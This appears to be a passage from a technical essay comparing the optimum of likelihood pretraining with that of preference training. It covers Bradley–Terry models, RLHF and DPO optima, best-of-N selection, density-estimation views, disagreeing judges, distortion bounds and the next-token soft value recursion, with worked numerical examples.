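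Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that, for their idealised speakers, the cost of a sentence can be recovered from text probabilities. These speakers gain nothing by repeating a sentence, so its cost can be inferred from how rarely they repeat it, compared with how often they stop after saying it once. An ideal model of their text would therefore contain the probabilities needed to correct its own ranking for cost, as long as a sentence's value is the information it conveys.

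Real writers do not cooperate. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested a related prediction of the same theory. After "I have two cats", the sentence "I have a cat" adds nothing, so speakers who avoid redundancy should rarely write it. The test compares how readily a sentence follows another one with how readily it follows itself. With models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, the test separated implied sentences from others better than chance on a range of standard datasets, but mostly in the opposite direction. Implied sentences had higher scores, where the theory predicts lower ones. (Pairs that turned on "and" and "or" did follow the theory.)

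Model error seems unlikely to explain the reversal, because on the broad datasets it was clearer in models that predicted text better. Merrill, Wu and colleagues also looked for redundancy in books, news, reviews and other writing. Depending on the source, at least 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. They estimated that speakers who avoid redundancy would write such a sentence at most about once in 22,000 sentences. People repeat themselves to explain and to sum up, so the reasonable-sounding assumption that they avoid redundancy led to a prediction with the wrong sign.

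Copying can also make frequency a poor measure of preference. A corpus contains licence terms, press releases and jokes that one person wrote and thousands reproduced. Suppose writers choose between the two answers above by value alone, so that the careful one is 7.4 times as frequent. If every quick answer then appears in ten copies and every careful one in only one, the quick answer is more frequent again. Developers remove many duplicates from their corpora, which helps with exact copies. Some copying expresses approval, since people pass on what they like, but they also pass on footers that their software adds automatically.

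Then there is the question of whose value the frequencies reflect. The text distribution of Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen is an average over writers with different beliefs. One of their examples is a line from a Viking poem, which is much more likely to come from its legendary hero than from somebody reviewing a coffee maker. Averaging can upset the order even if every writer follows the exponential rule with the same temperature, nobody bears any cost, and the writers are also the judges. Suppose that there are two groups of people, each person writes one answer, and the shares are as follows:

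| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (60% of people) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Second group (40% of people) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Whole corpus | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

When people compare A with B, those in the first group choose A with probability 0.75 and those in the second group with probability 0.25. The average over everyone is 0.55, so most judgements favour A. The corpus nevertheless contains more B than A, because members of the first group mostly write C, and their preference for A over B therefore has little effect on the text. In a direct comparison, each of their judgements counts as much as anyone else's.

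In practice, the judges are usually not the people who wrote the text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, private information and buggy code among the things that internet text contains and that people do not want from a model. Some of the people who wrote such text got what they wanted from it, such as a sale or an angry reply. Context makes the mismatch worse, because a model prompted with poor code tends to continue with more poor code, as Korbak and colleagues observe. The continuation is a correct prediction of what comes next in the file, even if the user would like something better.

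### How much of the assumption agreement needs

A defender of the frequency reading can accept all this and still expect frequency and preference to agree often. On this view, log-frequency is value plus a remainder made up of cost, copying and habit. It ranks a pair wrongly only when the remainder favours the worse answer by more than the difference in value. If the differences in value and in the remainder are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, frequency and preference agree on 75% of pairs. If the remainder has twice the spread of value, they agree on 65%.

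Agreement depends mostly on the remainder being independent of value. If better answers are systematically harder to write, the remainder tends to be lower for them, and if this effect is strong enough, the agreement rate falls below 50%. This probably varies by subject. Naming the correct capital city takes no more effort than naming the wrong one, while a correct proof usually takes much more effort than a bluff.

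Li and colleagues could best reply that their derivation does not require internet text. It applies equally after supervised fine-tuning, which continues likelihood training on example responses, often written or selected for quality. Paid writers can follow the same guidelines as the judges, their wages compensate them for the effort, and reviewers can discard poor work. This removes or reduces most of the problems above and makes it more accurate to call the writers "experts". Li and colleagues also suggest including existing preference data in pretraining or fine-tuning so that the endogenous reward reflects it. Wulfmeier and colleagues likewise extract rewards from fine-tuning demonstrations, on tasks such as summarisation and mathematics.

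This is a good reply, but it changes the claim, because the preference now comes from the people who curated the data and likelihood training reproduces it. Better writers also have a lower temperature, so their text gives less information about any answer except the best. At a temperature of 0.125, an answer that is better by 1 is almost 3,000 times as frequent. Frequencies can show the whole ranking only if the writers also make mistakes, and make them in the right proportions. Demonstration sets often hold a single response per prompt, so the ranking among the other responses must come from elsewhere.

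Li and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, warning that a model trained on its own endogenous reward might reward itself for outputs that match its learned patterns but are false or harmful. They propose occasional correction by people or fixed rules.

### The probability of a verdict

A model at the likelihood optimum captures how often people approve of an answer, as well as how often they write it. To measure approval, one can put the prompt and the response into the model's context, add a question such as "Is this answer correct?", and use the probability of "yes" as the score. At the optimum, this probability is how often "yes" follows that text in the data. If readers approve of the careful answer 90% of the time and of the quick one 50% of the time, the careful answer scores higher however rare it is, because the score doesn't depend on how often people write each answer.

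Li and colleagues call methods of this kind heuristic because such methods assume, without proof, that a model's judgement can stand in for human values. The criticism is fair, but treating frequency as value also requires an unproved assumption. The formula for the endogenous reward also applies to the word "yes", but the response is now part of the prompt, so the constant W differs between the two responses and does not cancel when we compare them. Subtracting the reward for "no" from the reward for "yes" after the same question removes W and leaves α times the log-odds of approval.

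Verdict probabilities have also been used beyond text. *TOPReward* (2026) gives a vision-language model a video of a robot arm and a statement that the robot completes a certain task, then uses the probability of the word "True" as the reward. It uses "True" because, among the words compared, its probability differed most between successes and failures. There is no theoretical reason to prefer one word of approval to another, except that some are more common after the kind of text in question.

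For this to work, the corpus must contain answers followed by verdicts from knowledgeable people who say what they think. The choice of which answers get verdicts must also not skew the verdicts. For example, "no" will be too common if people mostly ask "is this correct?" when they already suspect a mistake, and "yes" will be too common if textbooks mark only model answers. Almost no exact response has a verdict after it in the data, so the optimum leaves most verdicts undetermined. A useful verdict on a new answer therefore depends on how the network generalises from verdicts on other answers.

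### Likelihood under "good" and "bad" labels

The judgement can also come before the text. Suppose that the corpus marks each response as good or bad ahead of its first word, and that a model has learned both conditional distributions. Bayes' rule then gives

P(good | x, y) = P(y | x, good) P(good | x) / (P(y | x, good) P(good | x) + P(y | x, bad) P(bad | x))

Suppose a response has probability 0.02 under the good label and 0.005 under the bad one. If the labels are equally common for this prompt, the probability that the response is good is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. If only a fifth of responses to the prompt are good, it is 0.5. This share is the same for every response to the prompt, so the ranking depends only on the likelihood ratio, which here is 0.02/0.005 = 4.

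The logarithm of this ratio has the same form as the score that Pukdee and colleagues derived for preference data. The ratio's denominator, the probability of the response under the bad label, is missing from a plain log-likelihood score. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response under each label is its overall frequency times its chance of getting that label, divided by the label's frequency. The response's overall frequency therefore cancels in the ratio, and the effects of cost, copying and the mixture of writers cancel with it.

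For example, labellers might mark the careful answer good 90% of the time and the quick one 50% of the time.

| Answer | Frequency | Frequency under "good" | Frequency under "bad" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.269 | 0.398 | 0.069 | 5.81 |
| Quick | 0.731 | 0.602 | 0.931 | 0.65 |

The model's likelihood ratio ranks the careful answer above the quick one. But the quick answer is still more frequent among responses marked good, so the model will write it more often when it generates text under the good label.

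The labels must carry information about the text that the context does not already give. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the mutual information between label and text given the context, which is the amount by which the label lowers the smallest achievable loss. In the example, that loss falls from 0.582 to 0.507. If labellers marked answers at random, it would not fall, and every ratio would be 1. The corpus also needs both good and bad responses to similar prompts, and labels that reflect the views of the judges in question.

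Ordinary pretraining text has few explicit labels of this kind, so researchers have added them. Korbak and colleagues split documents into sentences or lines, scored each with an automatic reward function, and put a "good" marker before those above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. They then trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and generated text under the good marker. This text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model trained in the ordinary way. The same classifier set the labels and measured toxicity, so the result measures how well the model learned the classifier's standard and is only indirect evidence of how well it learned people's.

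A threshold is also a poor basis for ranking. Each sentence has a fixed score, so at the exact optimum it has zero probability under one of the two markers. The ratio of its probabilities under the two markers can therefore separate good sentences from bad ones but cannot order two good sentences. Noisier labels would be better for ranking. If the chance of a good label is a logistic function of value, the log of this ratio equals value plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, which is exactly the score used in the Bradley–Terry model.

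Later work has varied the source and placement of the labels. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), mentions follow-up research that reduced toxicity with markers on only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning tag through unsafe passages but not safe ones. During generation, the method steers away from continuations that are likely to be followed by the tag. This makes the label a judgment of the text again, because the model predicts it from the text.

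Labels can also come from the corpus itself. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address in front of its text, so a user can later request text like that of a chosen site. But a ratio between two sites would mix quality with topic and house style. Castillo and colleagues extend the two markers to 844 semantic features, each switched on, off or left out for a stretch of text. This gives much finer control, but a feature such as a topic expresses a preference only if someone decides that more of it is better.

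A prompt can act as a label even when no labels have been added. Castillo and colleagues write the next-token distribution of an ordinary model as an average over possible sources, such as Wikipedia and Reddit, weighted by how probable each source is given the context. A few sentences in the style of one source shift the weights towards it. An instruction at the start of the prompt might likewise shift them towards good or bad writing.

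Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, built a score on this idea. One prompt told the model to follow strict ethical guidelines and another told it that it could produce any content regardless of ethics. The score of a response was the log of its likelihood ratio under the two prompts. They tried it with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, after instruction tuning, and checked the results against human choices:

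| Pairs | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model under the two prompts | 79.4% | 80.4% |
| From an existing safety dataset | 51.0% | 53.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the score works only on the model's own output, and Bayes' rule may explain why. In the first kind of pair, each prompt produced one response, and the likelihood ratio is the best available guide to which prompt produced which response. Agreement with people is high because the ethical prompt usually produced the response they preferred. Neither prompt produced the responses in the existing dataset, so there the ratio measures only which of two Llama 2 styles a response resembles more.

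## The optimum of preference training compared with the likelihood optimum

A developer who has the judges' comparisons can train on them directly instead of looking for the judges' opinions in a corpus. In its simplest form, preference training fits scores that maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Pretraining also maximizes likelihood, but it fits texts instead of choices and has a different optimum.

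### What the comparisons determine

For two responses y and y′ to a prompt, let ω be the share of judges who choose y, and let s = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) be the share that a fitted score r predicts. The average loss on this pair is

−ω log s − (1 − ω) log(1 − s) = H(ω) + KL(ω ‖ s)

Here H(ω) is the entropy of a single judge's choice, and the divergence compares two coin flips with probabilities ω and s. Pukdee and colleagues average this identity over all pairs, weighting each pair by how often the judges compared it. The entropies do not depend on r, so minimising the Bradley–Terry loss means minimising the average divergence from the actual choice probabilities to the predicted ones. Training therefore projects the judges' choice probabilities onto the set of Bradley–Terry models.

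In the running example, responses A, B and C have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the data, and the judges' preferences follow scores of 1, 2 and 0. Every divergence is zero when the fitted scores are 1, 2 and 0, or those numbers plus a constant. The fitted scores then match the judges' ranking and preference probabilities, however common each response is in the data. But the judges must compare enough pairs to connect all three responses. If they never see C, its score can take any value.

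When no scores fit the choices exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair is compared. In the first section's panel, 60% choose A over B, 60% choose B over C, and 60% choose C over A. If the panel compares the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict 0.5 for every pair. If it compares A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A above C and C above B, even though the panel's opinions are the same. This fit also predicts that 52% choose A over C, when only 40% do.

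Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on synthetic data. They altered a set of choice probabilities so that no scores could fit them exactly, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. After 131,072 comparisons, training came about as close to those scores as it did without the alteration. But the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 without the alteration. Most of that difference would have remained even with more data.

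### The ratio of two densities

Suppose that the preferred response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes independently from p₋. A triple in which y beats y′ then has probability proportional to p₊(y)p₋(y′), leaving out the prompt, and the opposite triple has probability proportional to p₊(y′)p₋(y). So, among the triples that contain both responses, the share won by y is

ω = p₊(y)p₋(y′) / (p₊(y)p₋(y′) + p₊(y′)p₋(y))

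Dividing the top and bottom by p₊(y)p₋(y′) turns this into a logistic function:

ω = σ( log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)) − log(p₊(y′)/p₋(y′)) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model with log(p₊/p₋) as the score, and it proves the result of Pukdee and colleagues that the first section stated.

The same kind of ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, an older method that estimates the ratio of the densities of real data and noise by training a classifier to tell them apart. *BSO* (2026) likewise describes direct preference optimisation as density-ratio estimation by logistic regression. Other density-ratio methods use different losses, such as squared error, but each loss is lowest at the true ratio. The choice of loss therefore matters only for models that cannot reach that ratio.

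Likelihood training on the preferred responses alone fits p₊ and learns nothing about p₋. If y beats y′ by a score difference of d, then

log p₊(y) − log p₊(y′) = d + log p₋(y) − log p₋(y′)

Ranking by the numerator alone therefore gets the pair wrong when the worse response is more than eᵈ times as common as the better one among rejected responses. It gets every pair right if all responses are equally common among the rejected ones, or if better responses are always more common there, though the latter would be odd. In general, it ranks responses too high if they are common among both chosen and rejected responses.

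*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) relies on the numerator. It ranks responses by their density among those a community has accepted, turns the ranking into pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and trains on those pairs instead of human comparisons. By the formula above, this should work best where the responses a community rejects follow no strong pattern.

Real preference data often violate the independence condition. In an example from Pukdee and colleagues, someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Developers can guarantee independence by sampling from separate "good" and "bad" generators, but then the learned score measures every difference between the two generators. If the good one uses more headings, headings raise the score even if readers don't care about them.

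More often, both responses come from one pool and a judge decides which is preferred. The preferred and rejected responses are then dependent, since a strong response that was rejected probably lost to another strong one. If the judges follow a Bradley–Terry model, the pairwise loss still recovers their scores exactly, because it compares the two responses within each pair. The ratio of a response's overall frequency among winners to its overall frequency among losers gives slightly different numbers. To calculate the difference, we need to know how often each response wins.

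### Training on winners

Let the pool be the samples of a base model at its likelihood optimum, which produces A, B and C with their data frequencies. Write w(y) for the win rate of a fixed response y against this pool:

w(y) = average, over y′ from P, of the probability that judges choose y over y′

For A, this is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.269 + 0.1 × 0.731 = 0.454. The first term counts a comparison of A with itself as an even split. The same calculation gives 0.677 for B and 0.247 for C.

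Someone now draws two responses independently from the pool, has a judge pick the winner, and keeps only the winners. The first response is y with probability P(y) and then wins with probability w(y). The second gives the same product, so

frequency of y among winners = 2 × P(y) × w(y)

This distribution is the optimum of likelihood training on the winners, and it is a special case of a formula that Zhang and Ranganath derive. In the example, the frequencies are 0.545, 0.406 and 0.049. B has gained a good deal, but A is still more frequent, because B wins only 1.49 times as often as A and is half as frequent in the pool. One round of training puts a pair in the judges' order if the better response's win rate is higher by a larger factor than its frequency in the pool is lower. Under Bradley–Terry, a score difference of d multiplies the win rate by at most eᵈ, so a good answer that is a thousand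 times rarer than a mediocre one remains less frequent unless its score is at least 6.9 higher.

The losers have frequencies 2P(y)(1 − w(y)), so the ratio of winners to losers is w(y)/(1 − w(y)), the odds of winning. The pool frequencies cancel, as they did with the good and bad labels. The logarithm of the odds is −0.19 for A, 0.74 for B and −1.11 for C, which matches the judges' order. The gap between B and A is 0.92, close to the true difference of 1. Discarding the losers loses the information needed to cancel the pool frequencies.

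There are two ways to let B overtake A without using the losers. One is to run a second round with new pairs drawn from the model trained in the first. The optimum of this second round has frequencies of 0.455, 0.523 and 0.022. The other is to make the judging less noisy. If the majority of judges decides each comparison, the winner of a pair is the better of two samples. This is best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of N candidates, with N = 2. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) writes a response's frequency after selection as its pool frequency times a factor that depends only on N, the share of the pool that scores below the response, and the share that scores no higher than it. With N = 2, B is selected unless neither sample is B, so its frequency is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, just above A's 0.48. With N = 4, B's frequency is 0.76.

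The win rate of the winners' distribution against the original pool follows directly. It is the average of w(y) over the winners, or 2 × the average of w(y)² over the pool. Since w has an average of one half over the pool,

win rate after training on winners = 0.5 + 2 × variance of w(y) over the pool

Zhang and Ranganath proved this theorem, extending an earlier result from judges who always choose the same way to noisy judges. The variance in the example is 0.0170, so the win rate is 0.534. Training on winners gains almost nothing if the model's responses are all about equally good. The win rate can be at most 2/3. It reaches this limit when the judges are perfectly consistent and no response occurs twice in the pool, because the responses' win rates are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12.

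### Staying close to the base model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward to comparisons and then trains the language model to produce responses with a high reward. A penalty keeps the model π from moving far from its starting point. If that starting point is the likelihood optimum P, the objective is to maximise

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ P)

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Define

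π*(y | x) = P(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition shows that the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*. Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum, though it reaches for it by a different route.

For two responses, the log-likelihood margin at this optimum is

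log(P(y | x)/P(y′ | x)) + (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/β

Preference training adds the reward difference, divided by β, to the full pretraining margin. B's pretraining margin over A is −log 2 and its reward is higher by 1, so B overtakes A when 1/β exceeds log 2, or β is below 1.44. The frequencies are 0.564, 0.362 and 0.073 with β = 4, and 0.413, 0.562 and 0.025 with β = 1. If B were a millionth as frequent as A in pretraining instead of half as frequent, β would have to be below 0.072 for B to overtake A. An optimally trained chat model can therefore still assign a higher probability to an answer with a lower reward.

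The judges' preferences can still be recovered from π*. The score β log(π*(y | x)/P(y | x)) equals the reward minus a constant for each prompt, so it orders all pairs as the judges do for any β. With β = 4, for example, π* gives A a higher log-likelihood than B, but the score puts B above A by exactly 1. Like the ratio of preferred to rejected responses, the score requires dividing by a second distribution.

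The regularised formula also gives the optimum of training on winners, 2P(y)w(y), when β = 1 and the reward is log w(y). Zhang and Ranganath derive a family of such optima, using different increasing functions of the choice probability as the reward. If the reward is the win rate w(y) itself, B overtakes A only when β is below 0.32. The threshold is this low because win rates lie between 0 and 1 and differ less than the scores do, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of its reward.

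Zhang and Ranganath also show that a lower loss in direct preference optimisation need not mean a higher win rate. Suppose the comparisons in the running example cover only A and B, and β = 1. The loss then depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A model that answers C 90% of the time and divides the remaining 10% between A and B in the ideal ratio has the lowest possible loss, but its win rate against the data is only 0.28. RLHF samples from the model during training, so a shift towards C can show up in the reward, provided that the reward for C is right.

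### Why the likelihood optimum wins half the time

Without a penalty, win-rate maximisation puts all the probability on B and achieves a win rate of 0.677 against the data. The likelihood optimum has a win rate of exactly one half under every judge without position bias, meaning one whose choice does not depend on which response comes first.

For such a judge, the probabilities of choosing y over y′ and y′ over y add up to 1, and two identical responses are each chosen with probability one half. If we draw one response from the model and another independently from the data for the same prompt, both have the distribution P at the likelihood optimum. Swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution, so each is equally likely to win. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, each is one half.

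Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, arrange the judges' margins in a matrix, where each margin is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. The average margin of any distribution against itself therefore equals its own negative, so it must be zero.

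The argument holds without the Bradley–Terry model, consistent judges or any connection between frequency and quality, but it fails if judges have position bias. If reading a response first raises the probability that judges choose it by 0.1, and they always read the model's response first, the win rate is 0.6 instead of 0.5. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias.

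A win rate of one half against human text is therefore no evidence that a model's likelihoods rank responses as judges do. In the running example the agreement rate is 2/3, under majority labels and equally common pairs. Different judges could make it 0 or 1 without moving the win rate. Nor does a win rate of one half identify the likelihood optimum. A model that answers B 59% of the time and C 41% of the time has the same win rate and an infinite loss, because it never answers A. (A model near the likelihood optimum has a win rate near one half, and a later section works out how near.)

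The optima compare as follows, with the base model at its likelihood optimum as the starting point for each kind of training:

| Generator | A | B | C | Win rate against the data | Excess loss on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood optimum | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Likelihood training on winners | 0.545 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.534 | 0.038 |
| Regularised optimum, β = 1 | 0.413 | 0.562 | 0.025 | 0.574 | 0.173 |
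| All probability on B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.677 | infinite |

Win rate and cross-entropy rank these generators in opposite orders. If win rate is what matters, as Zhang and Ranganath argue, the likelihood optimum is only a starting point, useful because its variety gives later training something to select from.

Training may not reach these optima. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on two conversation datasets, using a separately trained judge model both to label the pairs and to measure win rates. Training on preferred responses gave about the win rate that the formula predicts, but RLHF fell well short of its prediction. On one dataset, its win rate over the starting model was 54.6% with β = 1, 69.4% with β = 0.1, 63.9% with β = 0.01 and 70.5% with β = 0.001, whereas in theory it should rise steadily as β falls. Giving RLHF direct access to the judge model instead of a learned reward did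 not help. Across their variants of win-rate training, the drop in loss during training predicted the win rate better than any choice that changed the optimum. The table ranks methods by their optima, so a method lower in the table can still do worse in practice.

### Preference learning as density estimation

The last row of the table may seem a poor goal for a language model, because a model that reached it would always answer a given request for a poem with the same poem. One way to avoid this is to keep β above zero. Another is to treat the target of preference training as a distribution from the start.

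Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, assume that a judge has an implicit preference distribution p* over responses and chooses y over y′ with probability p*(y)/(p*(y) + p*(y′)), known as the Luce choice rule. This is the Bradley–Terry model with log p* as the score, so fitting a reward to the choices recovers log p* plus a constant. If the reward is the language model's own log-likelihood, the constant must be zero because the model's probabilities add up to 1, and the optimum is p* itself.

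For the judges in the running example, p* is proportional to e, e² and 1, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. A model with these probabilities has a win rate of 0.583 against the data and an excess loss of 0.310. If the corpus had contained the responses in these proportions, likelihood pretraining and density estimation from comparisons would have produced the same model. This is the case in the previous section where writers and judges have the same temperature.

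Adding the base model to the formula changes the result. Dumoulin and colleagues show that, for judges who follow the Luce rule, direct preference optimisation leads to a distribution proportional to P(y) × p*(y)^(1/β). If β = 1 and pretraining has already achieved perfect agreement, so that P equals p*, the optimum is proportional to the square of p*. The probabilities become 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016 because training has counted the same preferences twice. Dumoulin and colleagues also describe an objective whose optimum is a weighted geometric mean, proportional to P(y)^(1−a) × p*(y)^a for a weight a, which would leave P unchanged in this case.

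If the judges instead choose according to how much more a response appeals to them than its fluency under the base model would suggest, direct preference optimisation with a matching β recovers p* exactly. Both accounts of the judges can produce the same recorded choices, so the meaning of the optimum depends on an assumption about how the judges choose, which cannot be tested from the comparisons.

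The Luce rule is doubtful for text. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a small model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated judge. Under the Luce rule, it chose sentences of at most 20 tokens over sentences of at least 30 tokens 97% of the time, although it had learned to write only long ones. This happened because log-likelihood scores favour short responses. With length-normalised scores, the figure fell to 5%. The score people use to choose between two responses may differ from the distribution they would like responses to come from.

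*Beyond RLHF* (2025) adds a parameter for this. It assumes a target language model π° and a choice probability of

π°(y)^γ / (π°(y)^γ + π°(y′)^γ)

where γ is a positive number, in practice usually below 1. The reward is then γ log π°, so the target is proportional to exp(r/γ). The paper argues that RLHF cannot reach this target. If β stays fixed, the model remains tied to the base model however many comparisons there are, and if β shrinks to zero, the model collapses onto the best response. The proposed correction adds γ times the entropy of the model to the RLHF objective. With β = 0 and a correct reward, the optimum of the corrected objective is exactly π°. The paper proves that the divergence from the target to the trained model then falls in proportion to 1/n with n comparisons, provided that the model class contains the target and the comparisons cover it well enough.

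The correction made little difference on real text. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, the corrected method's win rates against human summaries were 73.0% with Pythia 2.8B and 84.0% with Pythia 6.9B, compared with 72.0% and 82.0% for RLHF. The standard deviations over three training runs were about one point. Win rate is also an awkward measure here, because it rises when a model concentrates on the best response and doesn't measure how well the model reproduces a target's variety.

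*Beyond RLHF* criticizes the RLHF objective for having no justification beyond itself, but the paper's own target has a similar weakness. In the running example, γ = 1 gives B a target probability of 0.665 and γ = 0.5 gives it 0.867, and both predict the judges' choices perfectly. Comparisons determine the reward, but not how often a model should write its second-best response. Anyone who wants variety has to decide how much, through β, γ or something else. Pretraining does not require this choice because the corpus shows how often people write each response.

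### Judges who disagree

All of this assumes that a single set of scores explains every judge's choices. Suppose that half of the judges follow scores of 2, 0 and −2 for three responses and the other half are indifferent. Each half fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Together, the judges choose the first response over the second with probability 0.690, and likewise the second over the third. A single set of scores would then require a probability of 0.833 for the first over the third, but the actual probability is 0.741. The mismatch arises because the average of several logistic functions is not usually a logistic function of score differences.

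A model trained on the pooled choices of people who disagree can fit their preferences badly. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two people comparing coffees at random temperatures, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot. A model trained on their pooled choices learned to favor lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes. Similarly, when half of the choices between texts came from a simulated judge who liked short sentences and half from one who liked long sentences, the trained model often generated sentences of medium length. With a single judge who liked both short and long sentences, it learned to generate both. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers' preferences without knowing who had made which choice, but the same technique failed on sentences.

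Likelihood training on text by the two coffee drinkers would avoid this problem. If each wrote down orders for the coffee they like, the likelihood optimum would be the average of their two distributions, with one peak at iced and another at hot. Averaging over writers can reverse the majority's ranking, as the previous section showed, but it does not produce a compromise that nobody wrote. In this case, the base model represents the population better than the preference-trained model does.

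Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility can be lost by assuming a single score for all users. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses between responses by a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are k times the utilities. A larger k means more consistent choices. RLHF fits one reward to everybody's choices, in effect inventing what they call a "mythical user". They measure the loss by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio, over populations of users, of the best available model's average utility to that of the trained model.

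Comparisons can favor the response with lower average utility even when there are only two responses. Let k = 5, and suppose that 60% of users prefer X to Y by 0.4 and 40% prefer Y to X by 0.9. Users in the first group choose X with probability 0.881, and users in the second choose Y with probability 0.989. X wins 53% of comparisons, but Y's average utility is higher by 0.12. The logistic function is nearly flat for large differences, so the second group chooses its preferred response only slightly more reliably than the first, although its preference is more than twice as strong.

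Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ)

The bound on distortion is 1.08 for k = 1 and 2.53 for k = 5. It grows with k because very consistent users reveal which response they prefer but not how strongly. Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a model that no other model beats on average, attains the bound. RLHF without a penalty has a distortion of at least about k when k is large, which is twice the bound. With a limit on the distance from the base model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in k, while that of Nash learning is no worse than without the limit.

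These are worst cases over all possible populations, and results may be better for ordinary ones. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. In the group that Nash learning served worst, the best single distribution over coffees still gave 1.28 times as much average utility as the learned one. Their own method, which trains a model that can respond differently to users from different groups, reduced this figure to 1.08. The bound for a single shared model does not limit such a method when group membership is informative about taste. For example, if one group likes only the first of two responses and an equally large group likes only the second, any fixed distribution gives an average utility of 0.5, while a model that knows each user's group can give everyone their favourite. Brodkey and colleagues show that the bound applies again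 in full if group membership carries no information about taste.

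## What the model class must be able to represent

The comparison so far assumes a model that can represent any distribution. A real network can represent only some distributions, so the optimum for each kind of training is whichever of these is closest to that training's target. The likelihood optimum and the preference optimum can then order a pair differently even when writers and judges agree about it.

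### Two targets and one class

The likelihood optimum reproduces the data's frequencies if the model class contains the data distribution P. The preference optimum reproduces the judges' choice shares if the class contains their score r, up to a constant for each prompt. Either of these realisability assumptions can hold without the other. For example, every model in a class might treat two prompts identically. If writers answer both prompts in the same way but judges prefer different answers, the class contains P but no score that fits the judges. If judges prefer the same answer to both prompts but writers answer them differently, the class contains the score but not P.

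To compare the two optima, we need a single class of models that can serve as both language models and scores. A language model's log-likelihood is a score, and any score r gives a language model with probabilities proportional to exp(r). So for both optima to be exact, a class of language models must contain both P and the distribution p* proportional to exp(r). If writers and judges share the same values and the same temperature, P and p* coincide, and the class only needs to contain that one distribution. Otherwise, a network large enough to represent one may be too small to represent the other.

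Agreement in order requires less of the model class, because any distribution that makes the preferred response more probable satisfies it. But a class that contains such a distribution can still fail, because training selects the member with the lowest loss, and that member may rank the responses in the wrong order.

### The value of what comes next

A judge scores a complete response, but a next-token model must give a probability to the first token before the rest exists. Blondel and colleagues show exactly what the model needs to know at that point. Let r(s, a) be the part of the score that token a earns after prefix s. (If only complete responses have scores, the last token can carry the whole score.) The logit that reproduces the whole-response distribution is

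q(s, a) = r(s, a) + W(s′), where W(s′) = log (sum over next tokens a′ of exp(q(s′, a′)))

Here s′ is the prefix s with a added, and the last token's logit is its own score because nothing follows it. This calculation reverses the inverse soft Bellman step used to derive the endogenous reward. It works backwards from the end of the response, adding to each token's score the soft value of all its possible continuations.

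Suppose all responses have two tokens, each either *a* or *b*. The reward for the first token is 1 if it is *a* and 0 if it is *b*. The reward for the second token is 3 if it is *a* and follows *b*, and 0 otherwise. The soft value is log(1 + 1) = 0.693 after *a* and log(e³ + 1) = 3.049 after *b*. Adding the first token's reward gives logits of 1.693 for *a* and 3.049 for *b*, which correspond to probabilities of 0.205 and 0.795.

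| Response | Total score | Probability | Probability if the first logit omits W |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.102 | 0.366 |
| ab | 1 | 0.102 | 0.366 |
| ba | 3 | 0.757 | 0.256 |
| bb | 0 | 0.038 | 0.013 |

The third column shows the probabilities under a model of whole responses, which takes the exponential of each total score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The last column is for a short-sighted model that chooses its first token by that token's score alone. It ranks ba below aa, although ba has the highest total score.

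The recursion is a bijection between tables of token scores and tables of logits. Next-token and whole-response models therefore have the same minimum loss, because the recursion or its inverse converts any model of one kind into a model of the other kind with the same loss.

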